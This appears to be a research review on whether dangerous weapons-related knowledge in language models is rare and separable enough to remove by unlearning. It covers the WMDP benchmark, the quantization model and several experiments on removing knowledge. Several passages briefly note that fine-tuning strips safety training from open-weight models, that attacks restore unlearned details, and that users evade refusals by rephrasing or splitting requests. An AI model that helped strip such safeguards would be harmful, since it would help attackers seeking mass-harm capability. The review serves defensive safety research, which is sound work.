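# Dangerous knowledge in language models: whether it is rare and separable, and the limits of unlearning it

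## How language models hold knowledge and what counts as dangerous

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by processing large amounts of text, and they retain much of what it contained. Nearly all of this knowledge is harmless, but a small amount could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and AI developers would prefer to offer models without it. Whether they can depends on how a model stores what it has learned. Some researchers expect the dangerous knowledge to be stored in rarely used parts of the model, where a developer could remove it without damaging the rest. Others think it consists mostly of ordinary scientific skill put to a bad use, so removing it would either damage the model's scientific ability or leave enough for the model to reconstruct it.

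### Learning that yeast makes dough rise

A model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The dough rose because of the", a decent model puts most of the probability on "yeast".

The machinery in between is a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a network as layers of simple processing units, or neurons, joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are the weights. A large model has billions of weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers that the neurons compute from a particular input, so they differ for every sentence and disappear afterwards. Whatever a model has learned about bread is in its weights, and its activations on a sentence about bread reflect the part of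 that learning in use at the moment.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design in which each layer has two main components. The attention component carries information between positions in the text, so that at the final "the" the network can take account of "dough" several words back. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. If x is the list of activations arriving at a position, the block in its simplest form computes h = f(W₁x) and adds W₂h to x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and f is a simple function that sets negative values to zero or close to it. Each number in h belongs to one neuron. The neuron's row in W₁ determines what it responds to, and its column in W₂ determines what it contributes when it responds. A neuron might, for example, respond to dough and raise the odds of "yeast", though real neurons rarely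 have such clear roles. Many researchers treat the MLP blocks as the main store of facts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, changed only these blocks when they tried to remove hazardous knowledge from models, because they took the knowledge to be stored there.

Training starts from random weights and compares the model's prediction for the next token with the token that actually follows. The next-token loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that gives "yeast" a probability of 0.02 has a loss of about 3.9 on that token, and at 0.5 the loss is about 0.7. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch of text. This procedure reserves no weights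 for knowledge about bread, and a sentence about yeast can change every weight that contributed to the prediction, including weights the model also uses for beer or grammar.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the long stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and uses text from across the internet. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more select set of examples, such as a few thousand polite answers to kitchen questions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so a developer can cheaply train a model to behave well, but someone else can also cheaply undo that training.

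### What makes knowledge hazardous

Hazardous knowledge is information or skill in a model that would materially help someone cause mass harm. It can be a fact, a procedure, or the ability to diagnose problems or plan work. A baker has all four kinds of knowledge about bread. She knows that very hot water kills yeast, and she knows a recipe. She can also tell from a flat loaf what went wrong, and plan a night's work so that forty loaves are ready by six. The hazardous forms of these four kinds may not be equally easy to remove from a model. A fact is a single piece of knowledge, whereas diagnosing a failed loaf draws on much of what the baker knows.

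The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That skill is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm, and so is much of the knowledge that worries developers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives two examples. Virology can help a researcher make a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen, and people who patch security holes need much the same knowledge as people who exploit them.

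It is less clear how much a model adds to what a determined person could do without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025, had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. The workflow was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that in work done at a computer, novices with models outperformed novices with the internet and even experts. The two results are compatible, since laboratory work takes physical practice that text can't fully supply. But models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the laboratory result is weak reassurance about current ones.

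Neither team had anyone make a weapon. A realistic test could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the results could do harm. Researchers therefore often use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "benign proxy tasks", such as growing low-risk bacteria. Research on removing hazardous knowledge faces the same constraint. When a public study reports that a method removed such knowledge from a model, what it removed was a safer stand-in, and readers have to judge how far the result applies to knowledge that is actually dangerous.

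### The WMDP benchmark

A standard stand-in for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. The group, a consortium of academics and technical consultants, wanted a public test because governments and AI companies were building private evaluations that covered only a few specific routes to harm, which left outside researchers with little to test their methods on.

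Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. In biology, the lowest level is textbook knowledge and the highest is, in effect, instructions for a weapon. WMDP's questions cover the middle level, which is expert knowledge that is a precursor to the most hazardous material, a component of it, or closely related to it. They reason that a model that loses the middle level will also lose much of the top level, and that this can be tested without publishing the top level.

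Specialists wrote the questions from threat models, which are detailed accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. To screen for safety, domain experts then flagged any questions they considered sensitive, and the group immediately dropped them. Two additional experts judged each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls.

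Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from the public version of WMDP. They tested a small model, Zephyr-7B, on these questions before and after trying to remove its hazardous knowledge, and both times its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions. This is decent evidence that accuracy on WMDP tracks knowledge of somewhat more dangerous material than WMDP contains, although it comes from one model and from questions in the same multiple-choice format.

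As a measure, WMDP is more informative when scores are low. Guessing gives a score of 25%. Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly, and GPT-4, then among the strongest models, answered 82.2% correctly. A model that scores near 25% probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can pick out correct answers and still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

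WMDP also serves as a target for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Unlearning methods use a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. They do not train on the WMDP questions themselves. Unlearning succeeds if the model's WMDP score falls towards 25% while its scores on other tests stay about the same. The other test is typically MMLU, which covers a broad range of school, university and professional subjects. *Distinguishable Deletion*, an unlearning paper from May 2026, still pairs the two tests.

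Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, thought some of its fields were better targets for unlearning than others. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability. They regarded cybersecurity as mostly dual-use, but saw better prospects in biology, where they thought some knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, could be removed without much harm to defensive work.

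### Refusing, screening and not knowing

Developers have three broad ways to keep hazardous knowledge from users. They can train the model to refuse. They can screen its inputs and outputs, usually with classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content and block it. Or they can change what the model knows by leaving material out of the training data, making the model unlearn it later, or confining it to a part of the network that they can delete.

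Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe refusals and classifiers as "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has". Suppose a developer wanted a chatbot that never discussed bread. After refusal training, it would refuse to give a recipe, but the link between dough and yeast would still be in the weights, and a user might get it out by asking indirectly. If the model had never learned about yeast, users couldn't extract that knowledge however they phrased the question.

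The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the developer's classifiers, and Casper and colleagues call such external filters trivial to disable. Refusal training is part of the weights, but it can be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research that undid safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The original developer cannot see any of this or recall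 the copies.

As Tse and colleagues write, "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user", but a user can still teach it to the model or supply the missing information in the prompt. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that difficult. Methods for removing knowledge from an open-weight model should therefore be judged by how much effort it takes to restore the knowledge.

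There is little time to work this out because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer, by only several months. A capability that one company now restricts with classifiers may soon be available to download without them. Z.AI responded by releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI released the full weights only when the safety evaluations were complete. Staging gives a developer time to find problems, but it offers no protection once the weights are public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. If developers could reliably produce such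 models, there would be much less reason to dispute whether weights should be released at all.

The case is less clear-cut for closed models, because the developer keeps control and can run every safeguard at once. Refusals and classifiers stop much of the misuse, but users still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can weaken its refusals. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, since a company can apply it just before deploying a model, and a user who then gets past the refusals can extract little dangerous knowledge.

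Anthropic also concedes that refusals and classifiers are difficult to make robust without degrading performance on harmless requests, which is most likely to affect people with good reasons to ask about viruses. Control over what a model knows would let a company give one version to a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another to the public. This depends on whether hazardous knowledge can be removed separately, and Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. For example, a model whose knowledge of yeast had been removed might still work out why dough rises from what it knows about beer and fermentation.

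## The claim that dangerous knowledge is rare and separable

The case for cutting hazardous knowledge out of a model runs as follows:

1. Hazardous knowledge is rare in the text that models train on.
2. Models learn rare knowledge as distinct units.
3. A model seldom uses those units for anything else.
4. A developer can therefore remove them at little cost.
5. Once they are gone, they are hard to restore.

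Any of these claims could hold while the next one fails, so each needs its own evidence. Suppose a developer wanted a model that knew nothing about a flatbread from one Alpine valley. Very few web pages mention it, but the model may have learned the recipe as a slight variation on flatbreads in general, which would leave no distinct unit to remove. If there is a distinct unit, the model may also use it for the bread of the next valley. And even if the developer removed the recipe without damaging other knowledge, a user might restore it by fine-tuning the model on two web pages.

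### How rare the text is

The claim about rarity is the easiest to check, since anyone with the training data can count documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came close to such a count when it filtered biology text out of the training data for a set of models. It drew up a list of terms from the roughly 24,000 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

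The list was designed to miss as little as possible, so it also caught a lot of harmless text. In a later stage of training, it flagged 9.36% of documents, and a classifier then cleared almost half of those. The 8.42% is therefore a loose upper bound on the share of documents that contain even the safer stand-in knowledge. The share that would materially help an attacker is presumably far smaller.

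But rarity doesn't distinguish hazardous knowledge from other knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, describes how a few facts appear constantly in web text while most hardly ever appear. The tail is the many facts and skills that each matter in only a tiny share of text. It includes rare diseases, the procedural rules of lower courts and most of what people have written in small languages, so a developer who knows only that something is in the tail knows very little about whether anyone would miss it if it were removed.

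The survey also gives a reason to doubt that rare knowledge forms distinct units. A fact's expected effect on the weights during training is proportional to how often it appears, so a rare fact gets a weak signal, and updates from more common text can overwrite it. Networks also represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work in which this overlap degrades rare features most. If that is right, rare facts are among the least likely to get their own neurons.

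### Rare, rarely active, localized, separable

Rarity in the training data is a property of the text, but three properties easily confused with it belong to the model. Knowledge is rarely active if the model uses it for only a tiny share of inputs, and such processing is called tail computation. Knowledge is localized if a small, identifiable set of the model's parts carries it. It is separable if a developer can remove it with little loss to other abilities, whether or not it is localized. Knowledge that isn't separable is entangled, because the same weights, training texts or reasoning steps also support abilities the developer wants to keep.

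A sourdough recipe in Faroese is rare in the training data, but processing it draws on a model's knowledge of flour, ovens and the order of steps in a recipe, which is also active on plenty of other text. Processing can also be rarely active without being localized. A pattern across thousands of neurons might appear only when the text is about one kind of bread, while every neuron in the pattern is also active on other topics.

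Predicting Python code is a narrow ability that seemed to have no clear location in one language model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to cut Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, down to one that only had to predict Python code. They compared removing the parts that seemed to matter least for Python with removing parts at random. After a moderate amount of further training on Python, the two versions performed equally well. The model did not seem to have separate "Python neurons", or at least none that their scoring method could find.

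Localized knowledge isn't necessarily separable either. If one small group of neurons stored all of a model's knowledge about yeast, a developer could find those neurons easily, but deleting them to stop the model from talking about bread would also damage its knowledge of beer.

Some evidence also suggests that finding where knowledge is stored in a model does little to help a developer change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers where a standard tracing method located a fact gave no insight into which layers were best to edit to replace that fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, similarly found that successful unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights that localization methods identify.

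These results could mean that location doesn't matter, or only that the methods for finding it are poor. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, could tell the difference because they chose the location themselves. They continued training two open models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on text that included personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let the text about each group change only the 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group. Then they applied current unlearning methods. The methods did well judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When they gave a simple method the right weights, it erased the details and the erasure withstood the attacks.

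So knowing where information is stored can make its removal both cleaner and more lasting. But ordinary models come with no record of where information is stored. The phone number of an invented person also has few connections to anything else a model knows, so the result probably applies better to isolated hazardous facts than to laboratory skill.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a controlled test of separability. They trained six small models on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text, and steered biology into a small group of weights for a share of the training that ranged from none to all. The longer the steering lasted, the more the models' internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects. They then used three standard unlearning methods to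 remove biology from every model, and compared the damage to other subjects at an equal level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the models with the most distinct representations of biology suffered about a quarter of the damage that the model trained without steering did. With the third, the model trained without steering suffered only 1.3 times as much damage as they did, a difference within the margin of error.

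All six models were trained on the same articles, so biology was equally rare for each of them. Rarity therefore cannot explain why the difficulty of removing it differed by a factor of four. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other things besides entanglement, but the experiment does rule out the choice of text or unlearning method as the cause.

Removing hazardous knowledge with little harm to a model's general abilities doesn't guarantee that the removal will last. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moved such knowledge into deletable blocks of a network and largely preserved those abilities, but it describes the result as "separation rather than destruction" because the full model keeps the knowledge.

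### The quantization model

Research on scaling laws gives one reason to expect distinct units. These laws describe how a model's average loss falls smoothly as developers add weights and data, yet particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly. To explain both, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a small procedure such as continuing a numbered list, and a network either has it or lacks it. Quanta that are useful more often reduce the loss more, so a well-trained network learns those first, and a bigger network learns more quanta.

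The frequencies follow a power law. If k is a quantum's rank in the list, the probability that a randomly chosen prediction relies on it is

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With α = 1, a model uses the second quantum a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. A smaller α makes the frequencies fall more slowly and leaves more of the total in the tail.

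The scaling law follows in a few lines. Suppose that each prediction relies on only one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network has learned that quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on every prediction that relies on a later one. Summing pₖ over all ranks beyond n gives the share of such predictions, which is roughly n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)). The average loss is therefore

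Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

and the part of it above the floor a shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n grows in step with the size of the network, and researchers can estimate α from a plot of loss against size.

Michaud and colleagues also assumed that a network learns a quantum once its training data contains some threshold number of examples that use it. This assumption doesn't support the claim that removed knowledge is hard to restore. A quantum is rare because few examples of it occur in ordinary text, but someone who fine-tunes a model can supply the examples directly.

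The evidence for the model is good on an artificial task. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on strings of zeros and ones. The first part of each string selected one of 500 puzzles, and the network had to determine whether three particular positions in the rest of the string held an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more common puzzles, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. But they had built the task to satisfy their own assumptions, so the results show that the mechanism can produce scaling laws but don't establish whether language works the same way.

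The support for language is tentative, as they say themselves. They measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, an open family, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights (not counting the ones that encode the vocabulary). The largest model didn't fit the curve, and leaving it out gave α = 0.083. If the theory is right, a plot of the quanta's frequencies against their ranks on logarithmic scales should then have a slope of about −1.08. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, reasoning that two predictions that depend on the same weights probably use the same quantum. Many of the groups made sense, and their sizes had a slope of about −1.24 on the same kind of plot.

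Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes are compatible, but this is a weak test. When they tried the same grouping method on the artificial task, it gave a slope of about −1.1, although the true slope was −1.4. Most individual tokens also failed to show the sudden improvement the theory predicts for a single quantum. The loss on them improved at several model sizes, which could mean that several quanta contribute to one prediction, or that what models learn isn't discrete. Michaud and colleagues said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption.

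Researchers still use the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training repeatedly on a limited amount of text. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model can accurately predict how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

### How much lies in the tail

The tail's share of a model's work depends heavily on α. The table applies the formula for pₖ to the 10,000th quantum and all later ones.

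| α | Origin of the value | Share of uses beyond rank 10,000 | How often a prediction uses the 10,000th quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen for illustration | 0.006% | 1 in 160 million |
| 0.24 | Slope of the groups in the smallest Pythia model | 10% | 1 in 430,000 |
| 0.083 | Loss curve of the Pythia models | 44% | 1 in 270,000 |

With α = 1, a developer could delete every quantum beyond rank 10,000 and hardly anyone would notice. With α = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured from the loss curve, the same deletion would affect about 44% of all predictions, even though each deleted quantum is very rare. These percentages are rough because α is uncertain. They also count quanta that no existing model has learned, because the theory assumes an infinite list. At this α, about 30% of uses lie beyond rank one million. A model that had learned exactly the first million quanta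 would need those beyond rank 10,000 for about a fifth of the predictions it had learned to make, which is well below 44% but still far too many to lose.

Average loss cannot show whether one rare unit is gone. Suppose that removing the 10,000th quantum cut the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.02 wherever a prediction relied on it. The loss on those tokens would rise by about 3.2, but with α = 0.083 the average over all text would rise by only about 0.00001, too little to notice among the ordinary variations between training runs. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about training, during which the loss falls smoothly even as a model acquires particular skills suddenly.

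A developer who wants to know whether hazardous knowledge is gone therefore has to test for it directly, and the same is true of damage to other knowledge. If unlearning a dangerous fact about a virus also removed a rare fact that vaccine researchers rely on, neither the average loss nor a broad test such as MMLU would be likely to show it. Even when a study reports that removal did almost no damage on average, the model may still be substantially less useful to the few people who work in neighbouring fields.

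Because the tail as a whole is large, the argument for removal supports at most removing a narrow, well-chosen target, not everything a model seldom uses. Each rarely used unit is dispensable on its own, but together they may account for much of what makes a large model better than a small one, since in the theory a large model improves on a small one only by learning more of the tail.

### Whether the units are independent

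The theory treats quanta as independent. Only frequency determines the order in which a network learns them, and no quantum requires another to be learned first. If that were true of hazardous knowledge, deleting one unit would leave its neighbours intact. Michaud and colleagues noted in 2023 that it might make more sense to arrange quanta in a hierarchy, and the 2025 paper on narrow AI calls independence one of the main limitations of the earlier work. Liu and colleagues found that language models mostly learn combined skills after the simpler skills that make them up.

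Hazardous skill seems especially likely to violate the assumption. A baker diagnoses a flat loaf using the same knowledge she uses to bake a good one, and much troubleshooting in a virology laboratory presumably relies on general laboratory knowledge in the same way. If a dangerous ability is mostly a combination of common units, the text that describes it may be rare even though the units are in constant use. Deleting the units would harm the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Deleting only what joins them might work for a time, but the model might be able to recombine them by reasoning.

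Independence is more plausible for isolated facts, such as a date or the name of a strain, and the five claims may well all hold for these. How far they hold beyond such facts depends on where a model's general ability comes from, an open question that Michaud and colleagues raise at the end of the 2025 paper. If the ability comes from many specialised circuits, it should in principle be possible to keep some and discard others. If it comes from a single algorithm that the model applies to every subject, it may be hard to make a narrow model as strong as a general one, and a developer who wanted to remove a dangerous skill might find no separate circuit for it.

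## What the internals of trained models show about rare knowledge

The case for removal depends partly on two claims, that rare knowledge forms distinct units inside a trained model and that the model seldom uses those units for anything else. Researchers test both by recording which parts of a model respond to an input and by switching parts off to see what the model loses. So far they have done this with memorised passages, trivia, rare words, German and artificial puzzles. None of the studies covered knowledge of weapons, so any conclusion about hazardous knowledge is an extrapolation.

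### Curved and flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, provide some of the best evidence that rare knowledge is separable. They studied directions in a model's weights instead of single neurons. A direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions, and its curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move that way. Training leaves a model near a minimum of the loss, where a small step of size ε along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cε². The same step therefore does a lot of harm when c is large and almost none when c is close to zero.

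For a single memorised passage, some directions are usually sharply curved, because small changes to the relevant weights stop the model from reproducing the exact wording. When curvature is averaged over many texts, however, these directions look flatter than widely used ones. Suppose one direction matters to half of all texts, with a curvature of 1 for each, and another matters to only one text in 100,000, with a curvature of 1,000. The average curvature is 0.5 for the first direction and 0.01 for the second, so the second looks flat even though one text depends on it.

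To sort a real model's weights in this way, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. For each table of weights W in the MLP blocks, they recorded the activations a that went in and the gradients g on the output side. They averaged these into two tables, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. The eigenvectors of A, written vⱼ, are input patterns, and each has a number μⱼ for how strongly typical text excites it. The eigenvectors of G, written uᵢ, are output patterns, and each has a number λᵢ for how strongly the loss depends on it. The weights then split into components:

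W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ, which is high if ordinary text often activates the input pattern and the loss often depends on the output pattern.

Merullo and colleagues found that memorised passages activate flat components more strongly than other text does, as we would expect if those components serve memorisation. At one of the later layers, activations along the flattest half of the input patterns were on average 23.1% stronger for memorised passages than for ordinary text, while activations along the most curved tenth were 26% stronger for ordinary text. A typical component involves many neurons, so this knowledge looks separable even though it isn't localised in particular neurons.

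### What the model loses with its flat directions

Merullo and colleagues then deleted the flattest components from three late layers. The share of memorised training passages that the model could complete word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that trains the model on examples of the text to be forgotten did about as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model could still complete 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature method needed memorised examples only to choose which layers to edit.

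Merullo and colleagues also tested the edited model on other tasks:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a text supplied in the prompt (open-book facts) | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory (closed-book facts) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The pattern supports the idea that some of a model's knowledge is stored in seldom-used structure, which the model can lose and still be able to reason. The loss also depended on how rare the facts were. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives, among the rarest relations in the test, fell by 78%. The rarity ranking was approximate because it came from an earlier model with different training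 data.

The drop in arithmetic is harder to explain. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still plan the calculation but no longer carry it out. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that arithmetic may need precise mechanisms that the model uses for little else. They caution that flat directions could hold such precise and sophisticated structure as well as memories. A developer who deletes flat directions may therefore destroy a valuable skill that relies on its own specialised mechanisms.

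The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 19.0 to 22.8. This corresponds to an increase of about 0.18 in the average loss, which is substantial for a general-purpose model. The edit selected components only by how little the average text depends on them, so it would treat a dangerous fact about a virus and a harmless fact about a small company in the same way. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased anything permanently, and they expect that memorised text would tend to resurface after further training.

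### Switching off German

An exploratory experiment from 2026 removed something much more specific from a language model with only 67 million weights, whose weight tables researchers had already split into simple components. Each component reads one pattern and writes another. The method looks for a split in which, on any given input, most components can be switched off without changing the output, even when an adversary chooses which ones. An AI system had labelled the components based on the text that activated them.

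The aim was to destroy the model's German and keep its English. The first attempt rescaled 16 components that seemed related to German, but it often damaged French, Spanish and Italian too because, according to their labels, most of the components responded to foreign languages in general. Only one label mentioned German alone. Adjusting a single number, the strength of that component, until its sign reversed brought the model's predictions of German down to chance. The loss on English rose by less than 0.1, and French and Spanish were almost unharmed, although nothing in the training objective protected them. Italian did suffer, and a closer look suggested that the component was not specific to German.

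The edit needed only about four tokens of German text, compared with about 32 for a standard fine-tuning method. That comparison understates how much German the method needed, because finding and labelling the components had already used plenty of it. A bigger limitation is that the edit suppressed German without removing it. Setting the number back to its original value would restore the language at once, so whatever the model knew about German was still in its weights. The component may be more like a switch for German than a store of its vocabulary. The model was also so small that it barely wrote coherent text in any language. Still, the experiment shows that a good map of a model's components can make an edit much more selective than rarity alone would.

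### Skills that depend on other skills

A model can lose its knowledge of German or of a chief executive's name without much effect on its other abilities. Many skills are less self-contained, and the 2025 paper on narrow AI by Michaud and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They extended the puzzles behind the quantization model and trained small networks on strings of zeros and ones. Each string began with four switches, each governing its own four positions in the rest of the string. With one switch on, the network had to determine whether that switch's four positions contained an odd or even number of ones. With all four on, it had to do the same for all sixteen positions together.

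Of 40 networks trained on the four simple puzzles along with the composite one, 27 learned the composite puzzle. None of the 40 trained only on the composite puzzle learned it, even after two billion examples. This is probably because a network trained on all five puzzles works out the four simple answers in its first layer and combines them in its second. Combining four answers is only a four-position puzzle, whereas finding a pattern in sixteen positions from scratch is extremely hard. Networks with a single hidden layer, which have less room to work in stages, learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

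The composite skill is an example of an ability built almost entirely from units that serve other skills. A developer who wanted to keep the simple skills could delete only the final step, and a network could presumably relearn that step quickly because the hard part would remain. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that the effect may be weaker in practice. They point out that developers can train self-driving cars without using a broad range of text.

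Researchers also tested whether networks keep unrelated skills apart. They trained networks on two families of puzzles that had no positions in common, so nothing about the task required the two skills to share neurons. Then they pruned each network, deleting the neurons that mattered least to the composite puzzle in one family. They removed as many as they could while still being able to restore performance on that puzzle with brief retraining. The pruning was meant to remove the skill in the other family, but a little retraining often brought some of it back, which showed that the two skills were entangled.

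Entanglement depended heavily on the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and other random details of training. With some seeds, aggressive pruning permanently removed the unwanted skill. So two networks with the same design, trained on the same kind of data, can differ in whether a skill is separable. If this is also true of large models, a developer couldn't assume that a method that worked on one model would work on the next, and would have to test each one.

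Michaud and colleagues made the outcome depend less on luck by training the networks further on the wanted puzzle, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. They could then prune more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning. This kind of entanglement therefore arises partly because ordinary training does nothing to keep skills apart. But they knew exactly which skill they wanted to keep, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model wants to keep nearly everything and can't write a short training set that covers it.

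### Neurons for rare words

Rare words offer a more direct test of whether models dedicate components to rare data. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, examined the last MLP layer in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They held one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed on rare tokens. About 1% of the neurons had much more influence than the trend among the others would predict. No such group appeared for common tokens, so the models had developed specialised neurons for rare words without being designed to.

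Liu, Wang and Li then asked whether these neurons formed a module. If so, the neurons should fall into tight groups that are active together, and some attention components should be devoted to supplying them with information. The neurons were somewhat coordinated, as their joint activity varied in fewer independent ways than that of randomly chosen neurons. But attention patterns for rare and common tokens were very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Removing any one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention component) had little effect on the specialised neurons, whereas removing every head in a layer cut their activity by 45% to 50%.

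The evidence that the specialised neurons are spread out is less clear than they suggest. In all five models they report, these neurons scored higher than random neurons on a standard measure of clustering, for example 0.39 against 0.17 in a Pythia model with a billion weights. The difference was statistically significant in only one model, and they concluded that the neurons were spread out. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) repeated the analysis with a different measure and a broader definition of rare words, and found that the specialised neurons scored about the same as random ones, 0.07 to 0.11 against 0.09 in the largest GPT-2 model. Both papers cover only the final MLP layer of fairly old models, and switching off one neuron at a time can miss knowledge duplicated across several neurons.

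The more serious problem for the removal argument is that these neurons matter for rare words in general, including the names of obscure rivers as well as those of pathogens. Deleting them would damage the model's vocabulary in every field. Rare words are also an imperfect proxy for rare knowledge, because an unusual laboratory procedure can be described entirely in common words.

### Mixture-of-experts models

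In the models discussed so far, every token passes through all the weights of each MLP block. Such models are called dense. Most of the largest language models now use a different design, the mixture of experts, which replaces the block with many smaller ones called experts. A small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it didn't pick. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that appears in several of these studies, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token. If one expert dealt with virology and nothing else, a developer could simply delete it.

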